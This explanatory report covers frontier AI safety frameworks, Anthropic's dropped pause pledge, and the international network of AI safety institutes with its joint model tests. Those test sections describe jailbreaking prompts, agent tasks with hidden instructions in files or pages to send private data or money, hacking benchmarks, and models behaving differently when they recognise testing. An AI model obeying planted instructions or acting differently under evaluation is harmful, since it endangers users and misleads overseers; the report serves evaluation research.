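| Analysing risks | A stated limit on risk, measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Security, safeguards against misuse, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Clear responsibility, independent oversight, audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and airlines. OpenAI's framework allows a board committee to review safety decisions, and G42 promises an annual external audit, but few other companies have anything similar. Companies would find it harder to fix risk analysis by copying each other, since even the best provisions combined reach only 39%.

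Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents against a deliberately demanding benchmark, much of which the companies never agreed to, so an 18% score does not mean that a company broke 82% of its Seoul promises. Because they graded documents, a company could score well by writing good promises even if it ignored them, and a vague framework would score badly even if the company's engineers were careful. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Graders who also consider research and published test results rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

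The Seoul commitments were meant to produce thresholds that people could check, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The difficulty is partly scientific. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) could not agree on what companies should do when a model crosses a threshold.

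Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies had weakened their frameworks during 2025. xAI's February draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers certain information. xAI also removed specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities after releasing Grok 4, a model that had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. Google DeepMind replaced a measurable definition of accelerated AI research, such as doubling the pace of 2020–2024, with a looser one. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If the companies published none, they failed to meet even the Seoul text's undemanding condition that they publish their reasons.

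### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic did publish its reasons when it made a larger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. The policy's if-then commitments required stricter safeguards for a model that passed a certain capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy without that pledge.

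Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

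*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a collective action problem behind these reasons. If Anthropic paused while its competitors continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic would be like the state in the race table that holds back while the other races, and gets 1 instead of 2. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt costly safeguards or pause.

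Anthropic kept the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had introduced in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. It turned some stronger measures, including security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts will review these reports only in certain circumstances.

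Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the old pledge as firm. One of them, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's essay defending the change, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought it better to break the commitments openly than silently.

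Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they came to view the change more positively as they studied it. But they worry that other companies will drop their own pledges without adding the new reports. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

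The policy had made Anthropic build better safeguards while they were affordable. But Anthropic dropped the pledge before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have become very expensive, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

The fourth paragraph of the Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, so the new policy seems to conflict with it. But signatories may change their approach to any paragraph if they explain why, and Anthropic explained at length. Nobody had the authority to settle the matter, and the Commitments did not assign any summit host or safety institute to respond when a company withdrew a promise. The next summit, in Geneva, was 16 months away. Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

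### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

Some who welcomed the Commitments in 2024 saw them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for regulation. METR, which had helped develop the idea of such frameworks, had already written in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

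Lawmakers have since adopted parts of the commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, including how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also builds on such frameworks. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework. The risk levels in that framework must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has already reached.

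The Seoul summit's contribution to these laws is less clear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by the end of May 2024, and lawmakers could have borrowed from those without a summit. But at Seoul, 20 companies promised to do what only a few had been doing, which made it harder to argue that a legal duty to publish a framework was unreasonable.

Voluntary promises can also give governments a reason to wait. After the Seoul summit, a journalist asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". This shows how officials can use a voluntary agreement to deflect a question about law, but it does not prove that a law would otherwise have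 come sooner, and Anthropic describes a more general loss of political interest in regulation.

A law that holds companies to their own frameworks can also discourage them from promising much. Under the Californian law, a company that writes "we will pause" and then doesn't pause risks a fine. It would risk much less by writing "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, and note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The European code reduces this problem by specifying some of what a framework must contain.

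## The first institutes and the founding of their network, 2023–2024

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul continued to judge their own models. At the same summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement on cooperation between public bodies that could examine those models from outside. Few such bodies existed at the time. Britain and the United States had announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan in February 2024.

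### The first wave

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and trace this type of institute to Britain. The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into UK AISI in November. The American institute (US AISI) belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Japan placed its institute in an IT agency under the economy ministry.

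Being part of government probably helped the institutes get access to models, because companies that refused to cooperate risked stricter rules later. Their technical focus attracted well-known researchers to join them, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, at US AISI. Having no regulatory powers kept them small and out of political disputes, and Araujo and colleagues think it also made companies easier to work with. But an institute that cannot penalise companies relies partly on their fear that another part of the government will, so it has less leverage if the government loses interest in regulation.

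The institutes had three functions (research, standards and cooperation), and evaluations were central to all of them. For example, an institute does research when it devises and runs a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Once others can repeat the test reliably, it can become part of a guideline, and a second institute can then run it and compare results.

The three institutes differed widely in how much they evaluated models. By May 2024, UK AISI had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people might struggle to control. It had also tested how easily users could get round the models' safeguards, and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. US AISI had detailed plans and a draft guide to preventing misuse, but had not published an account of its own evaluations.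 The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development, and planned to draw on its partners' tests. By October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues wrote, only UK AISI had published much about evaluation, the activity that supposedly defined all three institutes.

Some critics doubted that evaluations should be so central. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that developers can game the tests, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the settings where people use it. Others worried that institutes would become too close to the companies they depended on for access.

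The EU's AI Office, launched in early 2024, has a safety unit that does similar work, but as a regulator it can also investigate companies for breaching the AI Act. The table compares the main bodies as of autumn 2024, drawing on Araujo and colleagues and on CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by a Washington think tank with funding from Microsoft.

| | Home and legal basis | Staff | Budget | Power over companies |
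|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Science and technology ministry | Dozens of researchers | £100 million until 2030, or about £50 million a year | None |
| US AISI | NIST; Congress had not authorised it by law | About a dozen | $10 million for 2024–25 | None |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Still hiring | Unclear | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission; AI Act | About 50 expected in the safety unit | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the AI Act |
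| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Still hiring | $37 million to set up the centre in 2022 | None |

The two British budget figures are hard to reconcile, since £100 million would last only two years at £50 million a year. Even spread over seven years, the £100 million would exceed the American budget, although most of the leading developers were American. The US government had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the institute and related work. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that urged Congress to establish US AISI in law, which would have made the institute harder for a later administration to close or redirect.

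Other governments had made less progress. South Korea had chosen a government-funded electronics research institute to house its new body. Canada had promised C$50 million without saying over how many years, and two French research institutions had announced a joint evaluation programme. Canada and France have since established institutes, which both published advice for evaluators in 2026.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

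The institutes first cooperated in pairs. In April 2024, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding to collaborate closely, and the United States began a dialogue with the EU AI Office on evaluation tools. Britain also partnered with Canada and France.

The signatories in Seoul declared a broader aim in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), dated 21 May: a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed steps they "may" take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. They also hoped to make their methods interoperable, so that one institute could use another's work. They set no deadline and no rules on who could join.

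Over the summer, Kenya joined the network, while Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, took part only through the EU. The founding members were therefore Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute.

The ten members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Developers, academics, civil society groups and some scientists from non-member governments also attended. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members described the Network as a forum for technical expertise and chose four priorities:

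- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- common good practice for testing, possibly through joint testing exercises;
- shared guidance, for instance on how to interpret test results;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, by giving them information and technical tools.

The meeting itself had a narrower agenda. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, it covered the testing of general-purpose models, risk assessment, and synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI. Three members had just completed a pilot joint exercise in testing general-purpose models.

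The members agreed that a good risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Two institutes could meet all six conditions and still disagree about whether a model was safe enough to release, because the list does not cover how much risk is acceptable. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had advised the Network not to address that question, arguing that it was more about values than evidence.

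Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on preventing harms from synthetic content, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. The total seems to count only the first year of a four-year South Korean programme worth $7.2 million. Of the network's ten members, only the United States, Australia and South Korea contributed, and private donors supplied over a third of the money.

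At the same time, the United States announced a taskforce, led by US AISI, to test models for dangers to national security. Its members included the National Security Agency and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. No foreign institute belonged to it, so this part of US AISI's work remained outside the Network.

### Decisions, money and obligations

US AISI became the Network's first chair before the members had agreed on rules for the role. NIST announced that in San Francisco they would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. The Seoul Statement had set no procedure for making decisions, so CSIS described the process as consensus or opt-in "by default". Consensus lets any member block a proposal, while opting in lets interested members go ahead with a project without the rest.

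Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single organisation. It had no secretariat. The British and American institutes organised the meetings and passed on information, sometimes with help from other departments such as the US State Department. The Network also had no budget, and the $11 million went to research that each donor chose and paid for.

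Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat, with permanent places for Britain and the United States and one to three rotating places for others. A joint fund would pay for it and help poorer members take part. CSIS suggested meetings about every six months. In December 2025, the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced Britain's formal role as Network Coordinator and the Network's new name.

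The members have no enforceable obligations to each other. Each of the four priorities in the Mission Statement begins with "we plan to" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". If UK AISI discovered that a new model was unusually good at planning cyberattacks, it could tell all nine partners, only the Americans, or nobody abroad.

An institute would have reasons not to share its test results. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may refuse voluntary testing if they expect the results to be shared widely, and that some results affect national security. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities during a test could also help a rival build a stronger system. One member of the network, the EU AI Office, is a regulator, so a company that let an institute without regulatory powers test its model might worry that the results would reach a body that could penalise it.

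Adan and colleagues advised against giving the Network as a whole access to unreleased models. They thought companies cooperated with the British and American governments largely because the companies were based there and felt pressure from those governments, and that the Network could not exert the same pressure. Anthropic had already given access to a single institute in June 2024, when UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with US AISI.

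The members could share other things at little risk, such as testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from setting up an institute and views on which models to test. This would save a new institute a good deal of time, but the institute would not learn what its partners had found in the most dangerous models.

### A small club or a wide one

The argument for a small Network was that work on frontier models requires scarce experts and secure computers, and that larger groups tend to settle for whatever their least committed members will accept. CSIS wanted applicants to show a minimum of expertise before joining. It also argued that the members who contribute most should have the most say, which would have put the United States and Britain in charge. CSIS openly wanted the United States to lead, partly because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies.

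Supporters of a wider Network replied that harm from dangerous AI can cross borders, and that countries outside the Network might develop conflicting tests. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had developers close to the frontier but was not a member. New members might bring money and staff, and developing countries might notice risks that richer ones had missed. A group of mostly rich countries also has a weaker claim to speak for the rest of the world.

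Adan and colleagues tried to satisfy both sides with three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Those just starting out could join working groups and use some of the material, but could not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could take part in particular projects as observers.

Araujo and colleagues raised a different problem, that a tenth institute running the same general tests as the other nine adds little. They suggested that institutes specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which have roles in the chip industry, could study the control of computing power, while Britain and Canada could concentrate on research. Small countries could share a regional institute. But specialised institutes would depend on one another's findings, so members would have to share much more freely than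 they had agreed to.

Two of the ten founding members had not committed to creating an institute, which does not fit the capacity argument very well. Kenya's inclusion makes more sense as a step towards wider representation, though it was the only African member. The Network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

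### China's absence

China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the network's ten founding members. The United States in particular had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. Without China, any test method the members agreed on would lack the backing of a country whose companies were building some of the most capable models.

It was also unclear which Chinese body should take part, because China had no official national institute in 2024. Chinese organisations had formed the Chinese AI Safety Network, which some analysts described as an equivalent. Araujo and colleagues doubted this because the network appeared to have little government involvement and no website in Chinese. They could not tell whether it had contributed to the projects on its English website or whether its members would have done them anyway.

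The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry that evaluates models on its own platform, was a stronger candidate for a partner. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab had built a set of tests that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A Chinese standards committee had also told developers to watch for long-term dangers such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, although it required no specific measures. So there was technical common ground, although no Chinese organization was an obvious partner.

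Adan and colleagues suggested admitting China as a non-voting member, or inviting individual scientists and research centres as observers. Britain had done something similar at Bletchley, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. A working group with a fixed end date would limit the damage if cooperation failed.

These options address the members' reluctance to admit China, but not the possibility that China didn't want to join. The Chinese government preferred to cooperate through the UN, where it has a full vote and a veto in the Security Council. It had little reason to accept a lesser role in a group made up largely of American allies.

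### A technical forum or a source of standards

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, such as how to run a test so that others can repeat it. Most standards are voluntary, but they become binding if a law requires companies to follow them. The main international body for AI standards is a joint committee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In August 2024, 39 countries took part in the committee, which had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more.

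The committee works slowly and typically revises a standard every five years. If it had adopted a standard when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the next revision would be due in late 2027. Most of its members also know less about AI than the institutes do, and users usually have to pay to read its standards.

Adan and colleagues thought the Network could build agreement that standards bodies might later adopt, though they did not regard it as a standards body itself. They suggested starting with what a company's safety framework should contain, because the Seoul companies had promised to publish frameworks without agreeing on what one was. Kristina Fort, who also co-wrote the first-wave study, thought institutes could go further and set standards themselves under the right circumstances. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), she rated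 three ways of organising the work by whether each could keep up with AI, whether a broad range of countries and groups would accept its results, and whether it had enough expertise.

| | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Tests and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
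| The ISO/IEC committee, with advice from institutes | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary and technical compatibility |

The Seoul signatories could move fastest because they are few and broadly agree. Fort hoped that other countries would copy their standards, especially if the signatories made them binding at home. But most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, and China and the existing standards bodies might reject the standards.

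A process that included China could produce standards that both leading AI powers supported. Fort thought it might have to involve only the American and Chinese governments, since China could object to negotiating with a group of American partners. The main obstacle was American suspicion that China manipulates international organisations.

The ISO/IEC route would be the easiest to start because the committee already exists. However, each country has only one official representative, usually its national standards body. An institute could advise that body or try to get one of its own experts nominated, but it could not vote.

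The three routes can run side by side. The institutes could quickly agree on a test, use it for a year or two and then submit it to the ISO/IEC committee for wider approval. This seems more promising than any one route alone, because the committee's 39 countries would be considering a method that had already worked in practice.

Fort was rating arrangements that mostly did not exist yet. Her high mark for responsiveness looks a little generous in hindsight, because the Network did not complete its first guidance on good practice until 2026, well over a year after its founding. That is still much faster than a five-year revision cycle.

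The Network has so far remained closer to a forum. It wrote the guidance for independent evaluators to complement existing publications, especially one from NIST, the American standards agency. This gives NIST considerable influence over what the ten members recommend. In February 2026, NIST (2026) announced that its centre, by then called CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

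## The network's joint tests and shared guidance, 2024–2026

One institute can rely on another's test results only if both get roughly the same score from the same model. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network's members ran three joint testing exercises to find out how closely their scores agreed. Several institutes ran the same tests on the same models and compared their methods and results.

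| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models, at least one of them closed |
| Subject | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data; hacking |
| Languages | English, with one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
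| Size | Three public question sets | Up to 699 prompts per language; 130,800 hacking attempts | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks, ten attempts each |
| Who ran the tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Britain, with repeats by Australia and Japan | Singapore; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |
| Graders | Software | An AI model, then people | Two AI models, then people; software for hacking |

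The scores below describe models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do much better or worse on the same tests.

### Three scores for one model

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three benchmarks (standard sets of questions). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes the tests in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers and the United States 96.4%.

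The institutes exchanged their code and the model's answers, and found two causes. One was the limit on how much text the model could write. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the scoring program finds no answer and marks the question wrong. The other was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the right answer is 18 and the model writes "18 dollars", a program that accepts only "18" marks it wrong.

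Fixing these problems raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, close to the American figure, while Britain's was 94.8%. Singapore's errors fell from 10.1 per 100 questions to 3.8, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the way the institute ran the test.

The institutes' scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, but here they had deliberately tested the model in different ways. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time improving its instructions for this test, and got 82.7.

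This benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer) and recall (*R*, the share of words in the reference answer that are also in the model's answer). The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie", its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.8. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise its score without improving its reading comprehension.

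All three SQuAD2.0 scores were legitimate. The British score better reflects what the model does with simple instructions, and the American score better reflects what it can do with careful ones. Because the Americans changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the comparison does not show which change helped more.

Only the United States ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American institute had written its worked examples in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

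### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The second exercise followed that suggestion. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages, and Britain led a smaller part on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language tests.

The 699 English prompts covered jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules (251 prompts), privacy (148), and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime (100 each). Institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though only part of the set for some languages. Singapore put them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People at the institutes who knew the language then graded the same responses, and their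 grades overrode the model's when they differed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though on privacy both models did worse in English than in their best other language. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable response to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

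The AI judge's reliability varied greatly by language. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead. A laboratory that relied on the AI judge alone would tend to report its models as safer than human graders would judge them to be.

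Translation can also change what a test measures. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, graded responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, so helping with the request was no longer a violation. The institute also found that models sometimes steered users towards a legal alternative without refusing, so a grader who looked only for refusals would miss safe responses.

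Most of these results come from a single run with few graders per language. Repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough to suggest that the results were not entirely due to chance, but small differences between languages mean little.

For the hacking part, Britain gave Mistral Large 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each. It also ran the model ten times on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives lessons about method but no scores for this part. One lesson was that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand had saved time, because members no longer had to work out afterwards why their results differed.

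### Testing what agents do

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States was not listed as a participant, although it attended the Network's July 2025 meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

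Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, about 2,800 runs in total, with simulated tools so that nobody lost real money or data. There were three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else. The agent passes if it does the task without obeying that instruction.
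- The request is harmless but careless, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks the user what to do.

Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open one, averaged 23%. Both did worse than the models in the language exercise, which only had to answer prompts, but the tasks and models differed too much for an exact comparison. The AI judges also did worse. One disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%.

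A single pass rate is hard to interpret because refusing is correct for some tasks and wrong for others, and because an agent can pass through incompetence. When a harmless request came with a hidden malicious instruction, both models did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts attributed this to the models being worse at following the hidden instruction in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

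The institutes disagreed on some details of scoring. The Canadian contribution reports Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1% and the French contribution reports it as 60%, an unexplained difference of four or five tasks. The French institute also objected to the prompt for the AI judges, which asked them to decide whether a task was malicious before grading the agent's response. The testers already knew the answer, so the institute wrote and tested a version without that question.

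### How settings change a score

The hacking tests in the third exercise come closest to a controlled experiment on why laboratories disagree. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model worked as an agent that had to find a secret string of text, for example by decoding a file, so software could check the answer. The institutes first ran both models with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

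**Sampling.** Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more approaches on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F was barely affected, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. (The list of key findings at the end of the report mistakenly swaps the two models.)

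**Number of attempts.** Each model attempted every task ten times. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so on 45. One laboratory might report the average success rate, while another might count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the first method would give an average score of about 30%, while the second would have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of counting the task as solved.

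A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of prompts. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts with the original prompt and 62.0% after the institutes added instructions on reasoning. Model F's score fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with another prompt. These differences may be due to chance.

**Tools and limits.** Each agent could run commands through two tools, Bash and Python. When the institutes took one away, the agents usually managed with the other, and success rates fell only slightly. But this could take much more text. Without the Python tool, Model F used about 120 times more on Intercode. A laboratory with a tight limit on text might have recorded some of those successes as failures. Raising an already generous limit made almost no difference, because Model E mostly repeated itself when it had more room.

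Some of the test tasks were faulty. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In other tasks, the agent could not reach a file on the internet. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The tasks were still solvable, but a laboratory with better-maintained software would probably have reported higher scores.

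The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. With the original prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only about 10.5% on Cybench. A headline such as "model solves two-thirds of hacking tasks" is therefore of little use without the benchmark's name.

### The guidance of July 2026

In December 2025, the Network's members met in San Diego to discuss what they had learned about evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they agreed on and five they left open. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. By then, they had turned much of the agreement into their first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

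It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer that test models, often for businesses or governments. It covers tests graded by software or another AI model, and assumes that evaluators use existing benchmarks. Suppose a ministry hires an evaluator to find out which of two models answers tax questions better. The evaluator would proceed roughly as follows.

1. *Set the objective.* The evaluator writes down why the ministry wants the test and exactly what it should measure. "Knowledge of tax" is too vague, because it could mean reciting rules or applying them to a taxpayer's case. If both matter, the evaluator should measure them separately.

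2. *Choose a benchmark.* The evaluator surveys public benchmarks and reads some of their questions. A benchmark is of little use if both models answer nearly everything correctly. It is also unreliable if the models saw its questions in training, a problem known as contamination.

3. *Decide what to keep the same.* The evaluator must always grade both models in the same way, but need not always give them the same prompt. If the ministry plans to use one fixed prompt, the test should use it too. If the ministry wants to know what each model can do at its best, each may need a different prompt.

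4. *Elicit the models' abilities.* Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows the ability the test is meant to measure. The evaluator should do this on separate questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise the prompt may suit those particular questions and produce a score that the model cannot repeat on new ones.

5. *Run the test and keep logs.* The evaluator starts with a few questions to catch mistakes cheaply. The logs should contain every prompt, response and grade, as well as the model version, the company running it and all settings. With such logs, the institutes in the pilot could trace their disagreement to parsing.

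6. *Debug.* The evaluator reads some of the responses, especially failures, and compares the scores with published ones. A low score may mean that the provider is running a degraded version of the model. A high one may mean that the model found the answers online. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

For step 4, the guidance suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With a 200-question benchmark, the evaluator might use 4, 146 and 50. But a score based on 50 questions is imprecise. If a model gets 40 right, it scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%, so a second model that scored 86% might be no better. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with small benchmarks would probably do better to keep more questions for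 the final score.

Several of the guidance's recommendations match lessons from the joint tests. Evaluators should check AI judges against human graders on a representative sample, which the Japanese and Telugu results justify. They should also report uncertainty and run multiple trials per question. However, the guidance has no section on translation, although the members had learned a good deal about it and the eight points from San Diego included testing in different languages and cultures.

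The guidance also leaves out tests of safeguards and of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and advice on interpreting results. So it mostly doesn't cover the Network's tests of jailbreaking and fraud. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators would probably start with them. After Seoul, according to AISI, they planned to work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

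### Questions the members left open

Three institutes published papers on questions raised in San Diego. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's paper, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), covers testing a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service system built on it might invent a refund policy or issue a refund it should have denied. The institute advises evaluators to use a system as its customers do, with the same tools and filters, and to check what the system did as well as what it claimed to have done.

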